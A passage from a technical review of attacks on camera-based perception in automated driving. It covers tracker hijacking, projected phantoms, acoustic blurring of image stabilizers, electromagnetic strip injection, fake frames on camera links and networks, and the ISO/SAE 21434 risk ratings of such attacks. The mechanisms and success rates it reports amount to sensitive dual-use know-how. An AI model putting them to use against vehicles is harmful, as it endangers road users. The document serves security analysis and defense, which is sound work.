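To include memory in ordinary model tests, Wang and colleagues propose two new measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. They divide the distance d over which the model normally detects the sign into n equal stretches. Let hᵢ be the share of frames in stretch i in which a hiding attack works, and aᵢ the same for an appearing attack. If v is the car's speed and t is the shortest detection time that puts a sign into memory, then

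SysHA = Π hᵢ^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − aᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

where Π means multiplying over all stretches. The number of chances to store the sign during the approach is d/(vt). A hiding attack has to succeed at every one of them, an appearing attack at only one. In an example from their conference slides, an attack never works in one half of the approach and always works in the other. The usual average is 50% for both kinds of attack, but SysHA is 0% and SysAA is 100%.

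The frame calculation above assumes that one frame is enough to store a sign. The car then has 108 chances to store it, and an attack that hides 95% of frames succeeds in 0.4% of passes. If storing the sign takes a full second, the car has only 3.6 chances, and the attack succeeds in 83% of passes. The result depends heavily on t, the time needed to store a sign, but the parked-car test shows only that one second is long enough. Wang and colleagues averaged their scores over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. Their formulas treat the chances as independent.

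They then measured printed hiding attacks on stop signs outdoors, each against the model it was designed for:

| Attack | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 42% | 10% | 24% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 85% | 57% | 82% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89% | 57% | 14% | 3% | 48% | 75% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

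RP2 hid the sign in practically every frame beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, and these close-range detections greatly lower its score. But a car traveling at 30 mph needs about 13 m to stop even with hard braking (7 m/s²), so it can't stop in time if it first recognizes the stop sign at 8 m. SysHA still counts this as a failed attack. A score that ignored detections after the last safe braking point would rate RP2 as considerably more dangerous.

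Against six models they were not designed for, the three attacks hid the sign in 39.1% of frames on average, but their average SysHA was only 12.6%. RP2 and FTE scored higher on these models than on their own targets, possibly because neither attack had a stretch here as weak as the worst ones in the table.

SIB also has an appearing version, which was about a third as successful as its white-box hiding attack when measured by frames. With memory included, the appearing attack did better, scoring 87.6% against the hiding attack's 45.1%, and 64.2% against 12.4% on unfamiliar models. Refining an appearing attack may bring little benefit. One design that raised RP2's per-frame success by about 22 points improved its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

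When an attack changes a sign's label, its effect depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in the car's memory. If it does, an attack on a speed limit sign has to succeed when the car is close to the sign. Otherwise, it has to succeed when the sign first comes into view. GhostStripe was weakest at long range, so it would be better suited to a car that replaces earlier readings. Wang and colleagues did not test misclassification.

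### Hijacking a track

An attacker can also turn tracking against the car. Jia and colleagues proposed an attack they call tracker hijacking, aimed for example at the car ahead:

1. For one frame, a pattern on the car's rear makes the detector lose the real box and report a similar one slightly to the side.
2. The software matches the shifted box with the existing track and calculates that the car is moving sideways.
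3. Over the next few frames, the pattern hides the car, and the track continues in the false direction.
4. When the pattern disappears, the real box no longer overlaps the track enough to match. The software has to start a new track for the real car, while the false one survives for up to R frames.

The shift in the first step can be large. Overlap is normally the shared area of two boxes divided by their combined area. For two equal boxes of width w, shifted sideways by s, that is (w − s)/(w + s). Assuming the software accepts an overlap as low as 0.3, the box can move by up to 54% of its width. For a car 1.8 m wide, this is 97 cm in a thirtieth of a second, or 29 m/s sideways. A Kalman filter adopts only part of such a jump, but that is enough for the attack to work.

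A "move-out" attack makes the car ahead appear to leave the lane, so the following car may hit it. A "move-in" attack makes a parked car appear to enter the lane, to cause an emergency stop. As with memorized signs, the false object lasts longer than the real one stays missing. With the recommended settings, the real car stays missing for only 0.2 seconds after the detector recovers, or about 3 m of travel at 50 km/h, while the false track can last 2 seconds, or about 28 m.

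In digital tests by Jia and colleagues, attacking three frames in a row succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only hid the object. Ma, Wang and colleagues then developed a stronger version of the attack in *ControlLoc* (2024). In the version of the paper published in 2025, they point out that Jia's team had placed the false boxes by hand in its tests. When Ma's team generated real patterns with Jia's method, about 21% worked in digital tests and none in physical tests.

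ControlLoc first searches for the most effective place on the car's rear, which raised the success rate in digital tests from 20% at random positions to 85%. It then optimizes in two phases. Until the false box has replaced the real one, it adjusts only their confidence scores. After that, it adjusts the false box's position and shape. Optimizing both at once had made the two goals interfere with each other. In digital tests with four detectors and four trackers, 98.1% of attacks succeeded, after an average of 2.8 frames.

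For the physical tests in the 2025 version, Ma and colleagues mounted a 32-inch monitor on a car and inserted the patterns into an advertising video, using one frame to shift the car and three to hide it. They filmed it from a moving vehicle in 72 combinations of angle, light and background, then ran the recordings through the detector and tracker of Baidu's Apollo. The attack worked in 79% of clips overall, and in 87% of those filmed on a cloudy day, 77% in sun and 73% at night.

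Frame skipping could weaken this attack. If the video runs at 30 frames a second, the shifting pattern is on the screen for 33 ms, and a model that processes every third camera frame would miss it about two times out of three. An attacker could compensate by repeating the sequence.

It's also unclear how much the attack depends on the monitor. The published version calls printed patterns insufficient, but the 2024 preprint reported 77.5% success with printed patches.

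Ma and colleagues obtained the crash figures by feeding false tracks based on their recordings into a simulator. The paper's summary gives a 72.5% collision rate and a 96.3% rate of unnecessary emergency stops, but its results section gives 72.1% and 82.9%. When the software treated a laser scanner as the main sensor, the scanner often corrected the error, but 76.8% of attacks still succeeded when the camera was the main sensor. PercepGuard, which checks whether an object moves like its supposed type, missed 98.8% of attacks because the false track moves like an ordinary car.

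Other trackers need different attacks. *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) targeted Siamese trackers, which use neural networks to find a chosen object again in each new picture. Its attack, AttrackZone, succeeded 92% of the time and took 0.3 to 3 seconds on average. Ma and colleagues point out that it works on trackers that follow a single object, whereas current driving systems track many.

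Some newer driving models plan a path directly from the camera image, without separate detection and tracking. A brief error may fade as such a model replans, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect has to keep influencing it. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a car with a rear display to lead a following car to a different destination. A rear-facing camera monitored the victim's reaction, and software changed the displayed pattern if the victim turned too little. In simulation, the attack diverted the victim on 34 of 39 routes. The physical test used a DonkeyCar, a small model vehicle.

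### Phantoms

A phantom is a picture of a sign, person or other object that an attacker briefly projects onto a surface or shows on a screen. Wang and colleagues cite 2020 work by Nassi and colleagues on such "split-second" attacks. An ordinary picture of a stop sign may be enough, because the attacker wants the model to recognize the picture correctly and the car to treat it as a real sign.

A phantom that lasts half a second appears in 15 frames at 30 frames per second, or in 5 processed frames if the model processes only every third frame. Either count would satisfy a rule that requires three detections in a row, but a tracker that needs six processed frames would accept the phantom only if the model processes every frame.

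With spatial memorization, the picture does not have to stay visible. The parked-car test resembles a phantom attack but used a real sign, which three cars kept in memory for a minute after it was displayed for one second. The test does not show whether a tenth of a second would be enough, or whether the cars would have accepted a projected sign.

Daylight limits projected phantoms because a projector can only add light. A 3,000-lumen projector adds 3,000 lux to a one-square-meter surface. That is 10% of the surrounding light at 30,000 lux, but far more than the 400 lux typical of sunset. Daylight affects screens such as digital billboards less.

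### Slowing the software down

An attacker can also try to delay detections without changing them. Ma and colleagues mention attacks on the availability of a car's recognition system, its ability to deliver results in time. One possible target is non-maximum suppression, the step where a detector compares overlapping boxes and keeps the best one for each object. Comparing every pair among 100 boxes takes 4,950 comparisons, while 3,000 boxes take about 4.5 million. A pattern that produces thousands of candidate boxes could therefore slow the detector down even if the detector discards them all.

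If the processing time rises from 33 to 100 ms, the model processes only every third frame. If the frames were independent, this would raise the hiding attack's chance of success from 0.4% to 16%, but if they came in groups of 12 with the same result, the chance would not change. The delay would help hide a sign only if the gaps between processed frames were longer than the runs of frames with the same result.

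Delay matters more when the car has to react quickly. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 1.4 m for every additional 100 ms of delay. Delay can also distort tracking if the software counts processed frames instead of seconds. If the rate drops from 30 to 10 frames a second, six detections take 0.6 seconds instead of 0.2, and a false track can survive for 6 seconds instead of 2. Setting these limits in seconds prevents the false track from lasting longer. Capping the number of candidate boxes limits the delay itself, but if the cap is badly chosen, false boxes could crowd out real ones.

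## Interference with the sensor, the cable and the video stream

An attacker can interfere with the camera itself, the link that carries its data, or the video stream inside the car without changing the road scene. Injecting a signal later in the sensing chain generally gives the attacker more control over the picture but requires more access to the car.

### Sound and image stabilization

Some cameras reduce motion blur with an image stabilizer. Its motion sensors measure the camera's movement, and the stabilizer compensates by shifting the lens or image sensor, or by correcting the picture in software. Each motion sensor contains a tiny mass that shifts when the camera moves. Sound at the mass's natural frequency makes it swing, so the sensor registers motion even if the camera is still. The stabilizer then compensates for this false motion, which blurs a picture that would otherwise be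 sharp.

Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, modeled this blur. False sideways acceleration smears the picture in a straight line, and false rotation around the line of sight smears it in arcs. For rotation, the angle of the smear is

β = ωT

where ω is the false speed of rotation and T the exposure time. At 60° a second and an exposure of 10 ms, β is 0.6°, which smears a point 500 pixels from the center over about 5 pixels. At 1 ms, the smear is only half a pixel. By this formula the attack should work best in dim light, when exposures are long, whereas fine light stripes need short ones.

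The attacker controls only the direction and strength of the blur. Ji and colleagues' program tries different settings on a picture of the scene and uses the detector's labels and scores to find one that causes the desired error. In simulated tests on 400 driving pictures, the blur hid objects from all five detectors every time. Making a detector report one particular kind of object worked in 17% to 46% of cases on average, depending on the detector and the picture collection. For a stop sign, the rate never exceeded 16.5%.

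For the physical test, the team mounted a Samsung phone with an image stabilizer in a car and placed a loudspeaker about 10 cm from it. They drove through four kinds of scene at 20 to 30 km/h and ran the recordings through Faster R-CNN. Attacks that hid objects succeeded in 98.3% of frames, those that created false objects in 43.7%, and those that changed labels in 43.1%. Individual results behind the last two averages ranged from 15% for turning a traffic light into a person to 81% for turning a car into a bus, and each of those figures comes from a single five-second video. Ji and colleagues also suggest placing loudspeakers at the roadside, but their road test covered only the one inside the car. A camera without a stabilizer cannot be attacked this way. A later journal article, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors*, extended the tests to two lane detectors.

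Sound can also shake a camera directly. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) played low, audible tones while a webcam without a stabilizer filmed 100 pictures on a monitor. They suspect that the light, movable autofocus lens vibrated. At the most effective tones, the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5 fell by nearly 10%. They argue that low sounds could work from farther away than ultrasound, but their experiment provides no evidence about range, because they had fixed the webcam rigidly to the loudspeaker and the vibration didn't have to travel through the air.

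### How lost rows become colored strips

Any wire can act as an antenna, including the wires between an image sensor and its processor. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) showed how interference in these wires can change the colors of a picture. They moved a probe over a small camera setup and found that the picture broke up only when the probe was above the connecting cable, not above the sensor or the processor.

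The sensor sends its readings row by row, each row in a packet with a checksum, a number that reveals transmission errors. On the Raspberry Pi computer that Jiang and colleagues examined, the following happens:

1. Interference corrupts a row, and the receiver discards it because the checksum doesn't match.
2. The receiver writes the next good row in the place of the lost one, so everything below moves up by one row.
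3. In a Bayer pattern, rows with blue and green filters alternate with rows of green and red ones. After the shift, the software treats green readings as red or blue, and red and blue readings as green.
4. If another row is lost, the order is correct again, and the colored strip ends.

The strips are usually purple. Suppose a gray surface gives raw readings of 50 for red, 100 for green and 60 for blue. White balance normally multiplies red by 2 and blue by about 1.67 to bring all three to 100. After the shift, the red and blue positions hold green readings of 100, which white balance raises to 200 and 167. The green positions hold red and blue readings that average 55, so the gray surface turns purple. If many rows are lost, part of the next frame also appears in the picture.

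Jiang and colleagues produced these strips on eight cameras, including two dashcams in their original housings. The maximum attack distance was between 1.5 and 8.2 cm, depending on the camera, and a directional antenna extended it to just over 30 cm in a separate test. They could choose the position, width and number of the strips by timing the interference to the camera's readout.

To measure the effect on detectors, they pointed three of the cameras, including both dashcams, at a monitor displaying 100 driving pictures. A single strip changed the result in 82.7% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the detector. This count is lenient because a picture with ten cars counts as a success if one of them disappears. On average, the attack hid at least one object in 77.2% of cases, created one in 60.0% and changed a label in 27.8%.

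They also attached a small transmitter to the back of a dashcam mounted in a vehicle. All three kinds of error occurred when they ran the dashcam's pictures through Faster R-CNN, but they give no success rate and did not test the car's own driving software. Hiding or creating a particular object was possible in an ideal set-up. To do this on the road, an attacker would need the camera's current pictures, a computer fast enough to design the strips, and precise timing.

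A factory camera may respond differently. Kühr and colleagues note that longer links often carry the camera data over a coaxial cable in a proprietary format. Its outer conductor acts as a shield, which the thin, flat cable of a laboratory camera may lack. The effect also depends on how the receiver handles a lost row. If the receiver left a gap or repeated an earlier row of the same type, the picture would lose one row but the colors below would stay correct.

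### Simulated strips on 10,000 driving pictures

Collecting attacked pictures from real traffic is expensive, so Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, simulated the strips by swapping color values in chosen rows. They first checked the simulation against 300 pictures from real electromagnetic attacks, made by refilming 100 everyday photographs at three levels of severity. Twelve detectors lost similar amounts of accuracy on the real and simulated pictures. A statistical test found no significant difference, but with so few detectors it could have missed a moderate one.

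They then randomly divided 10,000 images from the driving dataset BDD100K into an unattacked group and three groups with increasing numbers of strips. Three models, HybridNets, A-YOLOM and YOLOP, detected vehicles and marked the drivable area. The table shows the relative loss of accuracy compared with the unattacked group, averaged over the three models.

| Task and conditions | 1–6 strips | 7–12 strips | 13–20 strips |
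|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detection, highway | 22% | 53% | 71% |
| Vehicle detection, city street | 10% | 36% | 59% |
| Vehicle detection, all 11 conditions | 8–22% | 34–53% | 56–71% |
| Drivable area, all 11 conditions | 1–3% | 5–8% | 11–14% |

The interference affected highway scenes most. Liao and colleagues suggest that busy city streets make the models rely on finer details, which makes the models harder to disturb. Distance could also matter, since a faraway vehicle fills only a few rows of the image and a single strip can cover all of it.

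The drivable area changed much less, but small errors there can be dangerous. In some pictures a model marked the oncoming lane as drivable, and in others a model left out much of the road ahead.

These figures describe accuracy on single pictures, not the behavior of a car. The detection score also includes boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001, far below any threshold a car would plausibly use, so a 71% loss doesn't mean a car would miss 71% of vehicles. Liao and colleagues leave the effect on systems that combine cameras with radar or laser scanners to future work.

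### Interference before the data become digital

A checksum protects only the transfer. If interference changes a reading before the sensor converts it to a number, the sensor sends the wrong value with a correct checksum.

In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021) controlled the brightness of individual pixels this way and disrupted barcode scanning. CCD sensors are an older type still common in professional and scientific cameras. Most consumer cameras use CMOS sensors, which are harder to control this precisely.

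*Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports a related effect on a CMOS sensor. With the antenna about 5 cm from the cable, translucent red, green and blue bands covered the picture, although no rows were lost. The researchers think the interference acted on the pixels themselves, but they haven't established the exact mechanism.

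The effect on recognition varied widely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues filmed 93 street scenes from a screen and tested six detectors. One YOLO version found 71.9% of the labeled objects without interference and 51.3% with it, whereas Faster R-CNN dropped only from 74.2% to 73.5%. Faster R-CNN had been the easiest of four detectors to disrupt with purple strips, so a detector that resists one kind of interference may not resist another.

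Distance remains the main obstacle to such attacks. *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 80 studies of attacks and defenses on many kinds of devices. Most attacks required physical access or a position close to the target. The review finds largely unverified the common assumption among researchers that stronger amplifiers and better antennas would extend the range. It also describes driving systems as harder targets because they are less accessible and it is difficult to inject a consistent signal into a moving vehicle.

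Manufacturers already test electronics against standards for accidental interference. Devices that meet those standards have still proved vulnerable to deliberate attacks, according to *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's defense uses the "optically black" pixels that many sensors already have. A cover keeps light off these pixels, and the camera uses them to determine what value corresponds to black. The road scene can't affect them, so an unexpected rise in their values suggests interference.

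If the attack raises a black pixel's value by δ, and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of escaping detection over r rows is

(N(θ − δ))^r

where N(x) is the probability that ordinary noise stays at or below x. If each row has a 90% chance of staying below the threshold, an attack on 50 rows escapes only 0.5% of the time. This assumes that the noise in different rows is independent. The same arithmetic can also cause false alarms. If noise alone exceeds the threshold in one row out of 1,000, at least one row in a clean 1,080-row picture will do so 66% of the time. A practical system would therefore have to set a high threshold or wait for several suspicious rows.

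In the best case, the detector missed 2.7% of attacks and raised false alarms at the same rate. If that rate applies to each frame, a camera running at 30 frames a second would raise a false alarm about every 1.2 seconds, unless the software waits for several alarms in a row. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used a laboratory camera with the antenna 5 to 20 cm away. The method can't detect a laser or a printed patch, because light doesn't reach the covered pixels.

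### False frames on the camera link and the car's network

An attacker who can connect to the wiring can replace the picture instead of disturbing it. Many cameras send their data over CSI-2, a standard link from the MIPI Alliance. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that the standard version neither encrypts nor authenticates the pixel data. Anyone who inserts a device into the link can therefore feed in fake video, which the processor will accept as the camera's own. Adapters that convert an ordinary video signal to CSI-2 are openly available.

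This gives the attacker complete control over the picture, regardless of the scene, lens and sensor. However, the paper's example is a smartphone. In a car, the attacker would have to reach the wiring and match the manufacturer's link and data format. Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 security papers and found only one that injects manipulated image data at the connection between camera and processor.

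Some vehicle cameras send their pictures over an internal computer network. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) considers an attacker who already has access to that network and inserts a picture of a stop sign or a red light into the video. The driving software then stops the car as it normally would. The paper presents this as easier than placing equipment along the road or sending commands over the network that controls the car, which manufacturers separate from other systems. The inserted picture bypasses the optics and the sensor, and also the encoder if the video is already compressed.

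The attack tool exploits GigE Vision, a protocol for sending camera pictures over a network, so the result doesn't automatically apply to cars with other camera connections. The proposed detectors ran on recordings from a test vehicle and on BDD100K. Changing the requested frame width is a simple way to hinder the attacker. A picture travels as one series of pixels, so a patch prepared for rows of 1,280 pixels no longer fits if each row has 1,300. Each row of the patch lands 20 pixels farther to the left than the one above it, and after ten rows the sign is 200 pixels out of line.

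### Dashcams: theft, altered recordings and live recognition

An intruder who breaks into a networked dashcam can't necessarily influence the car. The intruder might be able to copy the dashcam's video or alter its recordings without being able to change what a recognition model receives during the drive.

*EM Eye* (Long, 2024) demonstrated that an attacker can reconstruct a camera's video from the weak radio signals its circuits give off, without exploiting a software flaw. According to Keysight (2024), a company that makes test equipment, strong receivers could do this with dashcams and security cameras from up to 5 m away, though anyone that close can usually see what the dashcam sees. The attack only reads the video, so it does not affect recognition. Long also lists software weaknesses that could expose recordings, such as default passwords, guessable four-digit passwords and unencrypted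 connections. Earlier researchers had found these in networked cameras, and Long does not tie them specifically to dashcams.

Altering a dashcam's recordings after a drive could mislead an insurer or a court, or corrupt the training data for a later model, but it can't affect the drive itself. If the dashcam runs its own driver-assistance software, an intruder who controls the device could change the pictures during a drive, before the model receives them. This may cause a false warning that distracts the driver. Openpilot's device can also steer the car, so altered pictures could affect the steering.

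An attacker who has broken into a dashcam could influence a factory driving system only if the dashcam had a data connection to the car and the attacker had a way to reach the system's camera stream or controls. A dashcam that takes only power from the car has no such connection. Jiang, Ji and colleagues' vehicle trial affected only the dashcam's own pictures, and *STOP!* begins with an attacker already on the car's network, so neither shows a route from a dashcam to a factory driving system.

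### What authenticated camera data can prove

A camera can authenticate its data with a secret key. For each frame, the sensor calculates a short code from the key, the pixel values and a frame counter. The receiver checks the code, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. The counter prevents an attacker from replaying old frames. A digital signature works similarly, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, which makes it useful for recordings.

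A valid authentication code proves that the data came from a device with the right key and have not changed since that device processed them, but it can't prove that nobody manipulated the scene or the light entering the lens. A camera will sign an image of an adversarial patch, or of a screen placed in front of it, as it would any other image.

| Attack | Access in the published work | Tested on | Would authentication at the sensor reveal it? |
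|---|---|---|---|
| Sound that misleads the stabilizer | About 10 cm | Phone in a moving car | No |
| Interference with the pixels | About 5 cm from the cable | Laboratory camera | No, if it acts before digitization |
| Interference with the data link | Up to about 30 cm | Eight cameras, including two dashcams | Yes, as damaged data |
| False video on the camera link | Connection to the wiring | Described for a smartphone | Yes |
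| False patches on the car's network | Access to the network | GigE Vision video | Yes, if the protection extends to the network |

The protection an authentication code gives also depends on where the camera creates it. If only the recording software signs the video, it will certify false frames that entered at the camera link. A code created at the sensor would expose those frames, but it no longer matches after the ISP has changed the pixels, so the ISP has to check the incoming data and authenticate its own output. The receiver then has to trust the ISP as well as the sensor.

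The MIPI Alliance also has security specifications for cameras, so a car's vulnerability to false video on its camera link depends on whether the manufacturer has adopted them or added other protection.

Authentication also can't guarantee that a picture arrives. An attacker who damages every frame on the link can make the receiver reject them all, which leaves the software with no picture instead of a false one. The car then has to rely on other sensors, warn the driver or stop safely.

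## Threat models for automated driving

A threat model describes an attacker precisely enough for engineers to decide which attacks a car must withstand. For camera attacks, it needs six entries. The goal is what the attacker wants to happen on the road, such as making a car pass a stop sign. Access is how close the attacker can get to the car or its software. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the recognition model and the sensing chain that feeds it. Equipment can range from a printer to custom electronics. The time window is how long the attacker can act and how long the signal must keep working. The required effect is what the software must do for the attacker to achieve the goal.

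Researchers often leave the required effect out of their threat models, though it can matter most. For example, if a car remembers signs, a hiding attack has to work until the car can no longer stop in time, while an appearing attack may need to work only for a moment.

### Five attackers

The table leaves out frame selection, tracking and memory, because all five attackers have to get past them.

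| Attacker | Access and equipment | Time window | Stages the signal must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters a sign or the road | Roadside; printed pattern or paint | Minutes to install, then possibly days | Windshield, lens, sensor, ISP and resizing, plus compression if the model reads decoded video |
| Controls light nearby | Line of sight; lamp, laser, projector or screen | Usually the seconds of one approach | The same stages, in competition with the surrounding light |
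| Touches the camera | Parked car; film or small display on the lens | Minutes to install, then every trip | Strong lens blur, then the sensor and everything after it |
| Causes interference from close by | Usually centimeters away in published tests; loudspeaker or transmitter | As long as the device stays near the camera | For sound, the exposure and everything after it; for interference on the cable, transmission checks and everything after them |
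| Has software access | Malware or a connection to the car's network | As long as the access lasts | Only the stages after the point of entry, and any authentication there |

Real attackers can combine rows of the table. The more precise version of GhostStripe needs both a roadside lamp and a sensor installed in the victim's car. The route-hijacking attack by Sun and colleagues uses light from a screen, but the screen is on a car driving about 12 m ahead of the victim, so its time window is the whole trip. Their attacker either has a copy of the driving model or develops the attack on a similar model and relies on it transferring. The attacker doesn't need the victim's planned route or the model's live output.

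### Rating attacks under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434 is the car industry's standard for managing cybersecurity risk. Its users rate how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is, then combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard doesn't prescribe a formula.

Kühr and colleagues applied it to published camera attacks. They graded impact from 1 (negligible) to 4 (severe) by the possible injuries and the loss of vehicle functions. They added a criterion of their own, whether the attacker can choose the resulting error, and left out financial and privacy damage. For feasibility, they gave each attack points for difficulty:

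| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Black-box 0, grey-box 5, white-box 11 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made devices 9 |
| Expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Distance | Under 100 m 0, under 10 m 1, under 1 m 4, under 10 cm or remote 10 |

Up to 13 points means high feasibility (4), 14 to 19 medium (3), 20 to 24 low (2), and 25 or more very low (1).

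Suppose an expert with custom-made equipment can cause a fatal crash from within 10 m without knowing anything about the model. The points are 6 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 14, so feasibility is 3. Impact is 4. With I for impact and F for feasibility, the risk is

max(1, round(5 × I × F / 16))

which gives 5 × 12 / 16 = 3.75, or 4 after rounding.

The printed formula puts the factor 5 outside the rounding, so in the example 12/16 would first round to 1 and then become 5. This version can only produce 1 or 5, because a number between 0 and 1 rounds to 0 or 1. With the factor inside and halves rounded up, the formula reproduces all 16 cells of the paper's risk matrix, so this is almost certainly a misprint rather than an error in the ratings.

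The text speaks of 35 rated attacks, but the results table lists 38, which matches the 42 reviewed papers minus 4 that deal only with defenses. Counted from that table, the results are:

| Layer where the attack takes effect | Low risk (1–2) | Medium risk (3) | High risk (4–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Sensor | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Data preparation | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Application | 2 | 1 | 2 |

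Four attacks received the maximum of 5. Two use projectors, one aims a laser at traffic lights, and one blinds the camera with infrared light. Kühr and colleagues conclude that attacks on the later layers tend to do more harm but are often harder to carry out, because the attacker may first have to break into the software.

### How well the ratings hold up

The method does not account for how often an attack works, which distorts the score for attacker knowledge. A potentially fatal sticker attack by an expert with specialized equipment within 10 m gets 22 points and a risk of 3 if it requires white-box knowledge. If the attacker instead prints the same sticker and relies on it transferring, the attack gets 11 points and a risk of 5, even though transferred stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations on production cars.

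The score also depends on how a reviewer classifies a paper. Kühr and colleagues classify one lane-detection attack as black-box and give it a risk of 3. The attack is apparently the road patches of Sato and colleagues, who optimized them through the lane-detection software itself. Classifying it as white-box instead would add 11 points and lower the risk to 1.

Some of the low ratings seem justified. SIB, one of the three sticker attacks in the production-car tests, got a 2, and only one of its ten combinations fooled a car. An attack that used sound against image stabilizers got a 1, mainly because it had worked only within about 10 cm. That distance comes from the original experiment, though, so a better loudspeaker could change the rating even if the car stayed the same.

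The point tables do not account for lighting. They would probably rate FLASH as highly feasible, because it needs only a lamp within 10 m and no knowledge of the camera's software. But Domeke and colleagues found that even modest surrounding light weakens it. Daylight also weakens the infrared attacks. A rating that included the conditions, such as "4 at night, 1 by day", would be more useful to an engineer.

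A rating also applies only to one camera design, so it needs to be redone when the design changes. For example, adding temporal HDR could lower the risk from steady blinding light but raise the risk from FLASH.

Finally, each rating covers one attack on one car. A sticker affects the cars that pass it, while a software flaw may exist in every car of the same model. The method gives remote attacks 10 difficulty points because the attacker must first gain access, but it doesn't account for how many cars are then exposed.

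### From model errors to driving errors

The impact grades assume that a recognition error can lead to an injury. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested that assumption for attacks that hide stop signs. They printed five attacked signs, filmed each from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often a detector missed it in each of nine stretches of road. They then removed stop-sign detections at those rates in a driving simulator. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller of the kind used in openpilot.

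The car never ran the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs for each combination. The attacks had hidden the sign in about 45% of frames on average, and the best of them in 71.2%, but they mostly worked when the car was still too far from the sign to need to brake. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to brake, and one attacked sign was still detected in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m.

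The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. It is the unweighted average of the miss rates over the nine stretches, and the detector, YOLO v2, never found even the clean sign beyond 20 m. The same average for the clean sign is 66.4%, so the attack added only about 5 points to the miss rate of a weak detector.

Sign attacks can still be dangerous despite these results. Wang and colleagues later designed SysAdv, an attack that accounts for how large the sign appears at each distance and where the car has to start braking. It raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70%, presumably percentage points, since the rate under the earlier attacks was zero. That zero may be somewhat optimistic, because the simulator dropped detections at random, frame by frame, while real errors come in runs of consecutive frames.

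The evidence on distance errors covers only the model's output. Chen and colleagues produced a 34 m error in openpilot's driving model at close range, but the error shrank to about 8 m beyond 20 m. They ran no control software, so it is unclear whether a car would have moved closer to the one ahead. One of their defenses, which randomly resizes and pads the image, cut the close-range error to 5 m but left an error of −21 m at 60 to 80 m. If a negative error means the car ahead seems nearer than it is, this defense could cause needless braking.

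*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (March 2026) tested attacks on real hardware at a small scale. A robot car followed a track at 1 to 2 m/s, driving normally for 5 seconds and then under attack for 8 seconds. Each attack was tested in ten such runs. All the attacks assumed that someone had already broken into the car's software, except for one that used a projector to cast false lane lines on the floor.

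| Attack | Average steering deviation (robot's own scale) | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model's output | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Repeatedly optimized pixel changes | 0.42 | 68.5% |
| Projected lane lines | 0.27 | 4.0% |
| Delaying or dropping frames | Under 0.1 | About 75% |

Replacing the output had the largest effect, which fits the general pattern that attacks entering later give more control. The pixel attack is harder to interpret. Its limit corresponds to about 57 brightness levels out of 255, so the changes could be plainly visible. It started from random noise within that limit, then took ten steps that together could move each pixel by at most a tenth of the limit. Much of the deviation may therefore have come from the noise rather than the optimization. The frame rate dropped because the robot's own processor computed the attack.

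The last row probably looks harmless because the robot moves slowly. A 75% drop from 30 frames a second leaves about 133 ms between frames. The robot covers at most 27 cm in that time, but a car at 50 km/h covers 1.9 m.

Sun and colleagues' February 2026 study is the strongest evidence here that a visual signal can control a vehicle over the course of a drive. They prepared patterns for five steering directions, from 18° left to 18° right. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 simulated routes against each of two research driving models. Against one model, it succeeded on all 13 routes with one intersection but on only 10 of 13 with three, because the attacked car keeps steering back toward its own route.

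The attack worked fully in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. Heavy rain blurred the pattern in two of the other three, and in the third, a cloudy sunset, reflections from the lead car changed the pattern's colors. A filter that smooths suspiciously detailed areas reduced the attack's success from 13 to 9 of 14 routes, but on four of the five routes where the attack failed, the victim had already covered at least 98% of the way.

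The physical test showed much less. A model car, instructed only to go straight, drove indoors behind another model car carrying a phone screen. In one room, the patterns on the screen turned its steering by an average of about 20° to the left and 13° to the right. This shows that the patterns can control steering through a real camera, but not that they can divert a car in traffic.

### With and without a driver

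In a car with driver assistance, a driver who notices an error in time can correct it. At 50 km/h, the car travels 35 m in the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allowed for the driver to react. Many sign-recognition functions only display the sign, so an attack that hides a stop sign from the system mainly affects drivers who rely on the display instead of watching the road. Feldman and colleagues therefore include a distracted driver in their crash scenario.

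A driverless car has no such backup, but it usually has more sensors and a detailed map. It also tends to stop when uncertainty is high. Stopping prevents some crashes, but it also helps an attacker who wants to block a street or strand a passenger.

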